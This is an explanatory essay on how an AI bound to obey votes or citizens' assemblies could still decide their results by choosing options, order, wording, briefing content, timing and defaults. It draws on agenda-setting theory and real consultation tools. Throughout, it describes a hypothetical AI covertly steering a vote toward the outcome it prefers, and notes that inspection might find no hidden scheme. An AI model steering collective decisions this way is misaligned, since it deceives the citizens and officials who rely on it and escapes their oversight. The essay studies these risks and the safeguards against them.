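# How an AI That Defers to Votes and Deliberation Could Still Steer Them

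## How can an AI obey a vote and still decide its result?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human purposes and values. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that research on the problem has tended to assume a single human operator. This assumption leaves out a political difficulty. An AI that serves a whole city serves people who want incompatible things, and unless they agree on shared principles, some of them will end up forcing their values on the rest.

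One proposed solution is procedural deference, in which the AI acts on the result of an agreed collective procedure, such as a vote, a referendum or a citizens' assembly, rather than on its own view of the best outcome. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) gives an early version of this idea, arguing that the task is to find principles for AI that are widely considered fair, so that nobody has to identify the true moral theory first. Gabriel considers letting people vote on such principles, but leaves open how and where they would vote. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes the "fair process" view, developed by later writers, that people who disagree about values can still agree on a decision procedure they all consider legitimate.

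Procedural deference is attractive because people who will never agree about a meadow, such as a housebuilder and a birdwatcher, may both accept a vote about it. It also leaves engineers with less to do, because the AI needs to know only what the voters decided, not what is good. AI companies have already tried something milder. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) cites two trials. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public produced a written set of principles for a model. OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme funded 10 teams across 12 countries to explore ways for people to take part. Those trials gathered views on how AI should behave in general. Under procedural deference, an AI would also obey particular decisions.

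A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary residents, usually chosen by lot, who study a public question over several days and then recommend or decide something. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes one in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends on how their local government should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

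A deliberative poll surveys a representative sample of people before and after they learn about an issue and discuss it in small groups. James Fishkin introduced it to address the shallowness of ordinary polling. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, describe its result as a counterfactual estimate of what a better-informed public would think about only the options that the organisers fixed beforehand.

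### The flood plain

Suppose a city owns a flood plain on its outskirts and can build houses on it, restore it as wetland or leave it alone. Forty residents drawn by lot will decide. The city's AI must carry out their choice, and it will, whether that means hiring builders, hiring ecologists or doing nothing. The city has also asked the AI to prepare the meeting, so the AI lists the options, writes the briefing, answers members' questions and proposes a date.

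Let *c* be the whole set of choices that go into preparing the meeting, and *r(c)* the decision the assembly reaches after that preparation. Procedural deference requires the AI to do *r(c)* but doesn't limit its choice of *c*. If *r(c)* is "build" after one briefing and "restore" after another, an AI that picks the briefing also picks the decision, which it can then obey perfectly. If 38 of the 40 members would vote to restore after any preparation the city would accept, the AI can't change the result. It has the most influence where opinion is closely divided or half-formed, and those are probably the questions on which a city is most tempted to call an assembly.

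There are five points at which the AI's choice of *c* can matter.

An AI that obeys a vote can still change its result by setting the options or their order. Say 16 members of an assembly favour building on a meadow, 14 restoring it and 10 leaving it alone. If the option with the most votes wins, building wins. But if the AI, to be more precise, divides "build" into "build houses" and "build a business park", and the 16 split evenly, restoration wins with 14 votes, though nobody has changed their mind. If the assembly votes on the options two at a time, the order of the rounds can also affect the result. Human organisers already have this kind of power. CAST's *Using citizens’ assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from a British research centre, reports that an assembly's format and focus affect its outcome, and that policy actors often decide both. Software could spread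 this power more widely. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) lists, among possible uses of AI, a tool that lets citizens help set an assembly's agenda. With such a tool, a person or an AI would still have to sort the citizens' suggestions into a list.

An AI could influence a vote through the wording of the question. "Build 600 homes on vacant land" and "build on land that floods" can both accurately describe the same plan. People fight over such choices in court. *Lawsuit over voter ID initiative language is a California tradition* (Trevellyan, 2026) reports that a group that supports voter identification accuses California's attorney general of changing the language of Proposition 39 to mislead voters. The attorney general's office denies it.

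**The information.** Members voting on whether to build homes on a flood plain cannot survey the river themselves. The AI's briefing might tell them that the land has a 1% chance of flooding in any year, or that a house there has about a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. If the years are independent, these figures describe the same risk. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) says that an AI "expert on tap" for deliberating groups would have to select the most relevant facts and present them neutrally. Selecting them is the hard part, because which facts are relevant depends on whether one worries more about rents or wildlife.

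*AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action* (Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby, 2026) gives some early field evidence on AI in this role, from two small citizens' meetings in Kirklees, in the north of England, one with an AI assistant that had local knowledge and one without. The University of Leeds' *Launch of report on AI-assisted local mini-publics on climate change* reports a gain of about 37% in the quality of the citizens' policy proposals. It also warns that such assistants may interrupt the flow of discussion and leave people less confident in their own experience. With only one meeting of each kind, it is hard to separate the assistant's effect from differences between the two groups. But the warning applies to the flood plain case, where a member who remembers water in her kitchen may keep quiet about it if the assistant's map shows her street as dry.

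**The arguments.** Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can help people express positions they struggle to put into words, which *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) lists among their uses in deliberation. Suppose a member tells the AI that she feels uneasy about the houses. The AI can help her turn that unease into a strong argument about insurance costs, or it can thank her and move on. If it gives more help to the uneasy members than to those who favor the houses, the case for restoration will be better argued in the final discussion, even if the AI says nothing false.

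**Timing.** A vote on building homes on fields that flood could go one way in February, when the fields are under water, and another in September, after a dry summer, when the newspapers are full of stories about rents. The AI can propose either date, or call for further study until public opinion favors the result it is steering toward. Timing differs from the other four points because the AI only has to predict people's opinions, not influence them.

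### Steering and manipulation

All of this is steering, which means changing the result of a collective decision through how someone prepares or runs it. Steering need not be wrong. If the AI replaces an outdated flood map with a correct one, a majority for building may turn into a majority against, and most members would be glad of it. Manipulation is steering that is wrongful. Accounts differ on what makes it wrong (hiddenness, bypassing people's reasoning, intent or harm), but on most of them an AI would be manipulating the vote if it kept the outdated map in the briefing because it expected the map to produce the result it favoured.

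Steering can also be unintended. English land-use planning provides a real example, or nearly one. Greater Cambridge's planning service and the University of Liverpool built a tool called PlanAI to summarise what residents and developers write in response to draft local plans. *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), a blog post by MHCLG Digital, the housing ministry's digital team, reports that in a first trial the tool summarised three consultations in 16 minutes, compared with 18.5 hours by hand. Five more authorities then tried it. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that some of the tool's summaries at first did not distinguish issues that drew many responses from those that drew few, and that staff in Greenwich found some comments tagged to the wrong policies.

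If a report doesn't say how many people raised each objection, an objection from three hundred households looks the same as an objection from one. Nothing in the post suggests that anyone intended this, and the remedy was to adjust the model's settings. The post also doesn't mention any plan that changed as a result, so this was an opportunity to steer rather than a proven case of steering. The post describes the tool's output as impartial, partly because the tool does not weight people's views. That reasoning seems hasty, because leaving out the numbers gives every view equal weight, and a planner might not notice. A rule against only bad intentions in the AI would not catch this either.

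It is hard to see how the AI could prepare the meeting without influencing it. The briefing has to put some option first, and even alphabetical order puts "build" at the top. Giving each option equal space favours the one whose case is short. If the AI sends no briefing, members arrive with whatever they last read about floods in mind. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026), a guide for policymakers, starts from the assumption that no part of information processing is neutral.

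Even a plain summary requires judgement, as a test of Consult, a British government tool for analysing public consultations, suggests. *Consult* (2025), the official record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes how two policy advisers who had worked on a consultation sorted the same responses by theme. They agreed 62% of the time, though this figure understates their agreement because it gives no credit for partial matches. If two people who know the material sort it differently, an AI that summarises it has no agreed correct version to copy.

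Revel and Pénigaud argue that people's preferences take shape in the setting where someone asks for them, and that every method of measuring a "collective will", from opinion polls to language models, involves design choices. On their account, an assembly has no true will, independent of any procedure, that an AI could move it away from. So "the AI changed the result" has to mean that the same people would have decided differently after some other preparation, and someone has to specify which one. Some preparations are still better than others, since a wrong map is worse than a right one whatever the order of presentation.

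Revel and Pénigaud also want people to treat AI-assisted readings of the collective will as a compass, and they warn against using them to make binding decisions. This goes against procedural deference as applied here, because the flood-plain AI helps to produce a judgement and then executes it.

The obvious fix is to have a human clerk prepare the meeting and the AI carry out the decision, but the clerk will then steer the result, as clerks always have. This split also keeps AI out of the preparation only if the clerk works without AI, which is becoming less common.

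### What AI already does in public decisions

Today's consultation tools do the preparatory half of the flood-plain AI's job and leave the decisions to officials. Consult is probably the most consequential. It labels each response as for or against a proposal, extracts topics from batches of responses, merges similar topics, rewords them in neutral language and then matches every response to the final list. Each step discards some information. In a flood-plain consultation, "my children play there" and "otters breed there" might both end up under "green space". Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* objects to automated synthesis because compression determines what an institution sees and what it never learns.

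In October 2025 the British government announced that Consult had sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts spent another 22 hours checking the work. The review contributed to the decision to abolish Ofwat, the industry's regulator. According to the government's release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the tool agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. Matching either of two groups is easier than matching a particular one, so the fairer comparison is the F1 score, a measure of overlap on which 1 is a perfect match. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and they scored 0.74 against each other.

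So the tool does at least as well as people at this task, but its habits could recur in every consultation it handles, whereas human analysts' quirks vary from team to team. *Consult: register your interest* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned date for rollout across government. The planning authorities in Cambridge give respondents some protection by letting them correct the AI's summary of their comment before they submit it. In the most recent consultation, respondents could also opt out of AI summarising altogether, and about 5% did.

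AI also helps to write the proposals that people vote on. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) argues that AI will make citizen-initiated votes cheaper and more frequent by automating legal drafting and the mobilisation of supporters. Its main example is an imagined European referendum in 2029, but there is a small real case. Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no campaign experience, wrote two ballot measures on AI regulation with chatbots' help on the legal points, according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026), which draws on a Politico interview. The state cleared both for signature gathering, but Oldham then withdrew them, blaming intimidation, mainly by OpenAI. Neither had come near a vote. Chatbots had made the drafting easier, but qualifying for the ballot still takes hundreds of thousands of signatures, which typically cost millions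 of dollars.

Voters also ask chatbots what the proposals mean. California's November 2026 ballot carried 14 propositions, and for Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026), the reporter David Brancaccio tried using three chatbots to research them. Here AI supplies the information even though no city asked it to prepare anything.

Public trials of AI in live discussion are more modest than the laboratory experiments, in which AI mediators draft statements for a whole group to endorse. The think tank Demos ran one such trial with Camden Council in London. More than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them in social care, and 41 of them, randomly selected to reflect the borough, then deliberated online over three sessions. For part of the time, software alone facilitated the small groups, nudging people who had not spoken. Demos' *Keeping the human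 in the (Waves) loop* reports that 83% to 93% of participants felt they had opportunities to share their ideas in those parts, though there were long silences and some quiet members stayed quiet. The next trial was to be in South Staffordshire. New Local's *Waves Learning Network Session #1* (2025) gives its subject as the district's Local Plan, the document that guides what may be built and where.

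## How much can the one who sets the agenda decide?

An agenda setter chooses the options a group votes on and their order. Economists and political scientists have studied this power since the 1970s, mostly in legislatures, committees and school districts, and their results do not depend on the setter being human.

Much of the agenda setter's power comes from majority cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The 40 residents deciding about the flood plain could easily form one. In the earlier split, 16 wanted to build, 14 wanted to restore the land and 10 wanted to leave it alone. If the builders' second choice is restoring, the restorers' is leaving the land alone, and the remaining ten's is building, then building beats restoring by 26 votes to 14, restoring beats leaving the land alone by 30 to 10, and leaving it alone beats building by 24 to 16.

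If the AI puts two of these options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. An AI that prefers restoring the wetland can therefore get that result by saving that option for the second vote. Every resident votes honestly and every count is correct, but 26 of the 40 would have preferred houses.

*Equilibrium Agenda Formation* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2001) describes a case from the US House of Representatives in the 1950s that roughly fits the pattern. A bill offered federal money to local public schools, and an amendment by Representative Powell denied the money to schools that practised segregation. The original bill could have beaten no funding, but the amended bill could beat the original, and no funding could beat the amended bill. With the amendment on the agenda, no funding wins. Some opponents of funding may have voted for the amendment for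 that reason.

### The chaos theorems

Only some combinations of voters' preferences over three options produce a cycle, but cycles are the normal case when plans differ along several dimensions at once. Suppose a flood-plain plan consists of a number of homes and an area of wetland, so that each plan is a point on a map, and each voter prefers whichever plan is nearer to her ideal point. A median line is a line across the map with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) explain in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that a plan is unbeatable only if every median line passes through it. If three voters' ideal points form a triangle, each side of the triangle is a median line, and no point lies on all three sides, so every plan loses to some other plan.

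Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that if every plan can be beaten by another, a finite chain of majority votes leads from any plan to any other, including plans that every voter likes less than the starting one. Norman Schofield showed in 1978 that when plans vary along enough dimensions, chains of very small changes can also lead far from the starting plan. These results became known as the chaos theorems. The political scientist William Riker took such findings as a reason to doubt that a majority has any coherent will.

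McKelvey's assumptions strongly favor the setter, though. She knows every voter's preferences and can make as many proposals as she likes, however different from one another. The voters also decide each vote without considering what it will lead to.

### Why foresight may not help

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that voters who look ahead may do no better than voters who don't. In its model, the agenda setter makes one proposal per round for a fixed number of rounds. Voters choose between each proposal and the current default, the winner becomes the default for the next round, and the winner of the last round takes effect. The paper's example has four policies and three voters.

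| | 1st choice | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |
| Setter (no vote) | w | x | y | z |

The initial default is z, the setter's least favourite. She proposes y, which beats z with the votes of voters 2 and 3. Then she proposes x, which beats y with the votes of 1 and 2, and finally w, which beats x with the votes of 1 and 3. The group ends up with w, although all three voters prefer z to w.

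That is how short-sighted voters would behave. To see what foresighted voters do, one has to work backwards from the end.

In round 3 the setter proposes whatever she likes best among the policies that beat the current default. Only y beats z, so a default of z ends as y. Only x beats y, so a default of y ends as x. Both w and z beat x, and she prefers w, so a default of x ends as w.

Now suppose round 2 opens with z as the default and the setter proposes y. If the voters accept, round 3 starts from y and ends at x. If they refuse, it starts from z and ends at y. Voters 1 and 2 prefer x to y, so they accept, and round 3 ends at x. If round 2 opens with y instead, the setter proposes x. Accepting leads to w and refusing leads to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they accept, and round 3 ends at w.

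In round 1 the setter proposes y against z. The voters can see that accepting leads to w and refusing leads to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they vote for y.

It is rational for voter 1 to vote for y in round 1, even though she ranks it last, because the choice in that round is really between w and x. Her favourite, z, would not survive, since voters 2 and 3 would vote to replace it with y in the last round. All three could keep z by agreeing to reject every proposal, but voters 2 and 3 would have a reason to break the agreement at the end. Ali and colleagues do not settle how much a disciplined voting bloc would weaken the agenda setter.

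The setter doesn't need a long-term plan here. In each round she proposes her favourite among the policies that would win if that vote were the last. An AI would follow the same path if, in each round, it proposed whichever policy scored highest on its own measure among those a majority would accept. So someone searching the AI for a hidden scheme to get w might find nothing.

Earlier work had been more reassuring. In 1984, Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed that foresight protects voters if the setter has to announce all her proposals, in order, before the voting starts. She can then get only policies that the starting default doesn't cover. Policy A covers policy B if A beats B and every policy that beats A also beats B. In the example, z covers w, because z beats w unanimously and y, the only policy that beats z, also beats w. So the setter can't get w, and the best she can get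 is x. She announces x first and y second. A majority prefers z to x, but voters 1 and 2 prefer x to y and know that y will beat z if x is rejected, so they vote for x.

Whether the setter gets w or x therefore depends on whether she may change her proposals as the votes come in. Even fixing the proposals in advance protects voters less than it seems to. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that such results assume one particular type of agenda. Setters have more influence, even over strategic voters, when they can use every type that ordinary parliamentary practice allows.

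### When the setter gets everything

Ali and colleagues call a decision manipulable if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another policy that both the setter and a majority prefer. The term does not imply wrongdoing. When a decision is manipulable, the setter can get her favourite from any starting point if there are enough rounds, and three are enough when there are four policies. If the decision isn't manipulable, some starting points will keep her from getting it.

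When plans vary along three or more dimensions, almost every pattern of preferences has this property, including patterns in which the voters nearly agree with one another and the setter wants something far from what any of them want.

A setter who can attach payments to proposals can manipulate any decision, unless the voting rule gives someone a veto. Suppose three neighbourhoods are due to share £90,000 equally, and the setter wants the money for a project of her own. She first proposes to cut out one neighbourhood, pay the other two a few pounds more than before and keep about £30,000. Then she cuts out one of those two, gives a few pounds to the neighbourhood she excluded earlier, and keeps about £60,000. Two of the three now have almost nothing, so she can win their votes with a few more pounds each and keep nearly all of the £90,000. Ali and colleagues prove that three rounds are also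 enough when voters look ahead, under simple majority or any threshold up to two-thirds. If an assembly of 40 required 30 votes, the setter would need four rounds.

Where the property fails, a setter may do better by committing herself in advance, because voters will then believe a threat she would not later want to carry out. Politicians find it hard to commit themselves like this, but it might be easier for an AI if the city published the program that picks its proposals and promised not to change it.

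### One proposal and a bad default

A setter who can make only one proposal can't lead voters through a chain of proposals, but she can still exploit the default outcome, which is what happens if they vote no. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official who wants the largest possible budget and makes voters a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

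Suppose the median voter, the one in the middle when voters are ordered by how much they want to spend, wants to spend 10, and spending will be 4 if the official's proposal fails. If the median voter minds overspending and underspending equally, 16 is as good to her as 4, since each is 6 away from what she wants. She will therefore vote for a budget just under 16, so the official gets, with her support, nearly 60% more than she wanted to spend.

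The largest budget that can pass falls to just under 12 if the default is raised to 8, and rises to almost 20 if the default is cut to zero. If the default is 10 or more, the official can't get any increase. Spending may therefore be lower when the official can raise some tax without asking voters. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that "zero-base" budgeting, which requires each programme's whole budget to be justified afresh, could raise spending on programmes that nobody wants to close.

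They also imagine a highway department that offers to replace an old bridge. Voters will approve a more expensive replacement if the old bridge is in worse condition, although an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge whatever the old one's condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a design so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one. These voters understand the consequences of refusal and vote accordingly, whereas people who leave a pre-ticked box on a survey alone may just be careless.

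Oregon's school districts provided a way to check this. A district could raise a certain amount of tax without a vote but needed voters' approval to raise more. According to Romer and Rosenthal, that amount grew by 6% a year from a base tied to the district's spending in 1916. In many districts it was zero. School boards in those districts could therefore still threaten, in the 1970s, to close schools if voters rejected the proposed tax.

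*Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, a study of one state's school district referendums between 1981 and 1986, found that large districts used low defaults and the implied threat of closures to get more money than voters wanted to give. From 1987 to 1990, the state applied a "safety net" that set the default at no less than the previous year's spending. *The twilight of the setter?*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, found that this sharply limited what school boards could get by threatening voters with the default. This evidence covers only one state's school budgets, but it is closer to an experiment than most evidence about agendas because no board could choose its own default.

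### The flying club

Some of the evidence about the grouping and order of options comes from a large flying club that was to choose its fleet of aeroplanes by majority vote at a single meeting. Two of its members, Charles Plott and Michael Levine, describe the vote in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). Earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members held strong and conflicting opinions about those that were left. Plott and Levine had opinions too, and a chance to shape the agenda.

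A meeting with a few hundred options has to sort them into groups and eliminate whole groups at a time. If it settles the number of aircraft before it discusses which aircraft, for instance, it rules out some fleets before anyone has compared them with the eventual winner. In *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, Levine and Plott (1975) offered the club's vote and several series of laboratory experiments as evidence that such groupings strongly influence what a meeting chooses, and that the influence is regular enough to model mathematically. They admitted that nobody yet knew how widely this held.

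Other experiments suggest that committees don't choose just any option. *Committee Decisions under Alternative Procedural Rules* (Kormendi and Plott, 1980) compared committees under simple majority rule and under a closed rule, which restricts amendments. Under both, the core predicted the choices fairly well. The core is the set of options that no group able to change the result would want to leave. If the core predicts behaviour, an agenda setter should have the most influence where it is empty, as it usually is for majority votes on options that differ on several dimensions.

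### Which limits would hold against an AI?

Feld and colleagues think the chaos theorems exaggerate the danger, because majority rule pulls outcomes towards the middle. They measure this pull with the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every median line. Its centre marks the middle of the electorate, and its radius *r* is small when some option is close to unbeatable. A proposal always loses if it lies more than 2*r* further from the centre than the current default. So one vote can move the result outward by at most 2*r*, and *k* successive votes by at most 2*kr*.

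If *r* is 1 and the default sits at the centre, a setter needs at least ten votes to reach a plan 20 units away. To get the most from each vote, her proposals have to swing back and forth across the map by increasing amounts, which people might notice. A rule against large changes slows her further. If no proposal may differ from the default by more than 6 units, one vote can move the plan 2 units further from the centre when the default is 2 units from it, but only about 0.2 units further when the default is 30 units away. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small in most electorates.

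The same calculation applies to foresighted voters, because the setter in Ali and colleagues' model also ends up with the outcome that a chain of majority wins would reach. An AI can draft the next proposal in seconds, but forty people still have to vote on it. An AI with extreme aims won't move the outcome far toward them if the assembly votes three times over three weekends, but it might if members vote on their phones every evening for a month.

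The tendency of votes to move toward the centre does little to restrain an AI with moderate aims. An agenda setter can get from any default to any plan closer to the centre in at most two votes, whether or not the voters look ahead, and even moderate plans can differ on whose street floods.

Most human setters also have to guess what the voters want. An AI that predicted votes well would have much less guessing to do and would come close to the perfectly informed setter in the theorems. Feld and colleagues mention another obstacle, which the AI's forecasts would not remove. People may refuse to switch to a plan they only barely prefer, and long chains of narrow wins depend on voters making such switches.

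If a decision has just one dimension, such as the number of homes, extra rounds stop helping the setter once the default lies between what the median voter wants and what the setter wants, because any proposal closer to the setter's preference would lose. An AI can't get past this limit by working faster or planning further ahead. But Ali and colleagues note that a setter gains by adding other issues, even ones on which she already has what she wants. A vote about homes becomes much easier to steer once it also covers a bus route and a council-tax rebate. Since an AI can keep drafting such packages, someone else has to decide which issues the vote covers.

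Letting members add their own options is another strong check. Dutta and colleagues show that when any voter can propose anything, results become fairly predictable. If one option beats every other, and the voting rule always picks such an option when it is on the list, that option wins. The agenda setter can't prevent this by leaving it off the list, because someone who wants it will add it. Open amendment also has risks, since adding the Powell amendment to the agenda was enough to sink the bill. And if members ask the AI to write their amendments, or let it reduce two hundred suggestions to six, the AI regains much of its control.

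An option that beats all others is less of a safeguard when a group decides the same question repeatedly. Anesi and Yu (2025), in *No Way Out*, consider a committee that learns about a policy only by trying it. If reordering the agenda could never change the committee's choices, an interest group that forces its favourite policy through once never causes that policy to be used less often. Where the agenda does matter, forcing the policy through can backfire, because the committee learns different things and may turn to another policy. The condition that protects the committee from its agenda setter therefore also makes forcing a policy through less risky for lobbyists. An AI that could influence a single year's decision by means other than the agenda would benefit in the same way.

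The setter's power depends partly on having a deadline. Suppose the voters in the four-policy example could go on reconsidering forever. Once y was the default, they would refuse x, knowing that the setter would follow it with w, which a majority likes less than y. The setter would start from z and get only y. To get more, she needs a last round after which nobody can reopen the question. Ali and colleagues suggest that a setter without one may gain by inventing it, for example by declaring a crisis. They also observe that short rounds help the setter, because more of them fit in before the deadline. A fast AI shortens the drafting, though not the voting. Choosing the date of a vote is a further power. A city can't always do without deadlines, because builders' offers and grants expire.

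Requiring the last vote to be between the surviving proposal and the original default would constrain an AI no matter how fast it drafted proposals. Feld and colleagues note that Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally works this way. The surviving proposal then has to beat the status quo in a direct vote, so the setter gains nothing from a long chain of votes that she couldn't get with a single proposal. In the four-policy example she gets y, because only y beats z. The rule fails if the city keeps reopening the matter, since a plan adopted in March becomes the "original" default in June.

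It also leaves the AI with the power that Oregon's school boards had. If leaving the flood plain alone is a bad outcome, members will accept a plan well beyond what most of them want. A safety net like Oregon's helps when the default is a sum of money that the law can fix. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter has no control over the default, which was reasonable for a school board in 1978. But an AI that also schedules repairs to the embankment would have some control, because leaving the flood plain alone becomes a worse outcome every year the repairs don't happen.

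## How far do wording, option order and defaults move votes?

An AI that cannot choose the options can still choose their wording, their order, and the default for anyone who leaves the form blank. Researchers have mostly studied these effects by asking people how they would vote. Survey answers don't decide anything and rarely follow weeks of campaigning, so they are better evidence that an effect is possible than of how large it would be in a real vote.

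### Wording

In one of the oldest wording experiments, reported in 1941, Donald Rugg found that Americans were more willing to say their country should "not allow" speeches against democracy than to say it should "forbid" them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and also found a gap. Not allowing speeches is the same as forbidding them, so the two answers should match. They may differ because "forbid" sounds harsh, which puts off people without strong views.

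California's Proposition 8 was a 2008 ballot measure to bar same-sex couples from marrying. A Field Poll found that the wording mattered mainly to the 30% of likely voters who didn't already know about the measure, the blog Box Turtle Bulletin (2008) reported. Hastings and Cann later tested two titles for a similar measure in a survey experiment, which The Journalist's Resource summarises. About 39% voted yes under "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry", and slightly more than 50% did under "Protect Marriage".

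The gap of about 12 points is between two titles slanted in opposite directions. A careful clerk would write something plainer. *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*, by Barber, Gordon and colleagues, tested plainer questions on an online sample, with three versions for each of five policies, assigned at random. One version asked whether some group should have a right. Another said the law currently denied the right and asked whether to grant it. The third said the law currently gave the right and asked whether to take it away.

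Support for the rights averaged 78% with the neutral wording, 76% when people had to vote against removing a right, and 70% when they had to vote for granting one. The effect varied widely between rights and was largest among the least informed respondents. According to the appendix to *Status quo bias in ballot wording*, 39% would give the vote to people under guardianship for severe mental illness, but 58% would let them keep it. Support for same-sex marriage stayed between 81% and 83% whatever the wording. Most people had presumably made up their minds about marriage and had never thought about guardianship.

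Some of this effect may not be bias, because taking away a right that people already rely on may be worse than never granting it. The experiment also misinformed some respondents about the law in their own state, but when Barber and colleagues dropped those cases, the granting version still lowered support by about 9 points.

Ballot measures often do worse than polls on the same issue predict. In *Ballot Measure Status Quo Bias Survey Experiments*, Robinson and Warshaw (2022) tested whether effects like these explain the gap, using issues including gun background checks and marijuana. They concluded that status quo bias probably explains some of the gap but not all, and that it doesn't always push in the expected direction.

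Evidence from real votes is scarce because everyone in an election normally reads the same question. In 2010, however, courts ordered changes to the wording of two California propositions, and Fresno County failed to make them because of a clerical error. Its voters read the old text while the rest of the state read the new one. *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* (Binder, Childers and Johnson, 2015) found that the wording affected the vote on a little-noticed measure about sharing tax revenue, but found no statistically significant effect on a hard-fought attempt to overturn the state's global-warming law. Two measures in one county are too few to show how large such effects usually are, but the pattern fits the surveys.

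It also fits an experiment reported in a 2015 paper that the political scientist Craig Burnett co-wrote. Changes to the ballot text moved people's answers even on issues where Burnett expected firm opinions. The effect shrank greatly when people also saw which prominent interest groups had endorsed each side, which gave them something to go on besides the question.

Campaigners think the wording matters. For California's voter identification measure, Proposition 39, the attorney general replaced "Establishes additional voter identification and citizenship verification requirements" with "Prohibits citizens from voting unless they present government-issued identification". Lucas (2026), in *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast*, reports for the conservative Daily Signal that a judge sided with the attorney general in August. Voters rejected the measure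 in November (Lathan, 2026, *California voters reject conservative voter ID proposal*), but that doesn't show that the new wording caused the defeat. Burnett told Lucas that nobody can know whether wording changed a result without running the same election twice, though in a close vote it would be "safe to infer the language matters".

In April 2026, Virginia's legislature asked voters to adopt new congressional districts "to restore fairness", and 51% said yes. The state's highest court later ruled that the legislature had bypassed the required procedure. A shift of little more than one point would have reversed the vote. But in a fight over seats in Congress, voters have plenty besides the question's wording to guide them, so even here Burnett's inference seems a little hasty.

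### Order

California used to put incumbents first on most statewide ballots. In 1975 its Supreme Court struck down both that rule and alphabetical order, and since then officials have ordered candidates' names by a randomly drawn alphabet. That order applies in the first district, and in each later district the top name moves to the bottom, so candidates take turns in first place.

Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used the lottery to study 473 candidates in 80 races between 1978 and 2002. They estimated how many percentage points a candidate gained from first place compared with any other place:

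| | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republicans | −0.06 | 2.16 |
| Nonpartisan candidates | 1.95 | 3.44 |

The two figures for the major parties in general elections are indistinguishable from zero. Ho and Imai argue that reading about candidates takes effort, and some voters stop once another name doesn't seem worth it. Voters can learn most of what they want to know from a party label, wherever it appears on the ballot. In a primary every candidate has the same label, so more voters settle for an early name. Being listed first might have changed the winner in as many as 12% of the primaries. In *Alphabet Soup*, Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard also found, across more than 29,000 local elections in California, that candidates gained from being listed first and that non-white candidates gained more.

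Earlier researchers had reported much bigger effects. In one analysis, George W. Bush gained 9.5 points in California in 2000 from being listed first rather than last. Ho and Imai noticed that the share of registered Republicans varied with his ballot position in almost the same way. Voters had registered before the election, so ballot order can't have caused that. The lottery had by chance put Bush near the top in districts that were more Republican.

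The flood-plain options resemble candidates without party labels. If being listed first adds 2 percentage points to an option's share of the vote, that is 0.8 of a vote in an assembly of 40. The effect is probably smaller here, because members who have spent three weekends on three options will have read the whole list.

If position on the ballot affects propositions, it does so through voter fatigue, because each proposition is a separate yes-or-no vote. A voter who has tired by the twelfth question can skip it or vote no, but neither helps the first measure on the ballot win. Candidates on a list, by contrast, compete with one another, so a voter who stops reading early can still vote for the first name.

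The same contest appears further down the ballot in places with more local issues, and Augenblick and Nicholson (2016) used this difference to measure fatigue in *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*. Voters who had already faced more decisions abstained more often or relied on shortcuts such as voting for the status quo. They estimate that without fatigue, abstentions would fall by 8%, and 6% of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing.

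California's legislature put state bond issues at the top of the ballot partly to reach voters before they soured on spending. Yet propositions at the top have not clearly done better in California or Texas, after allowing for other differences between them. Augenblick and Nicholson's method is cleaner because it compares the same contest at different ballot positions, whereas statewide comparisons have to adjust for some propositions being more popular to begin with. Still, the differing results are a reason not to treat 6% as a general figure.

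### Defaults

Defaults have the largest measured effects, but most of the evidence comes from forms that people fill in for themselves. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes a study of organ donation in which 82% of participants chose to donate when that was the default, 42% when the default was not to donate, and 79% when there was no default. In a study of pensions, 86% of new employees participated in the plan when they were enrolled automatically, and 50% when they had to sign up.

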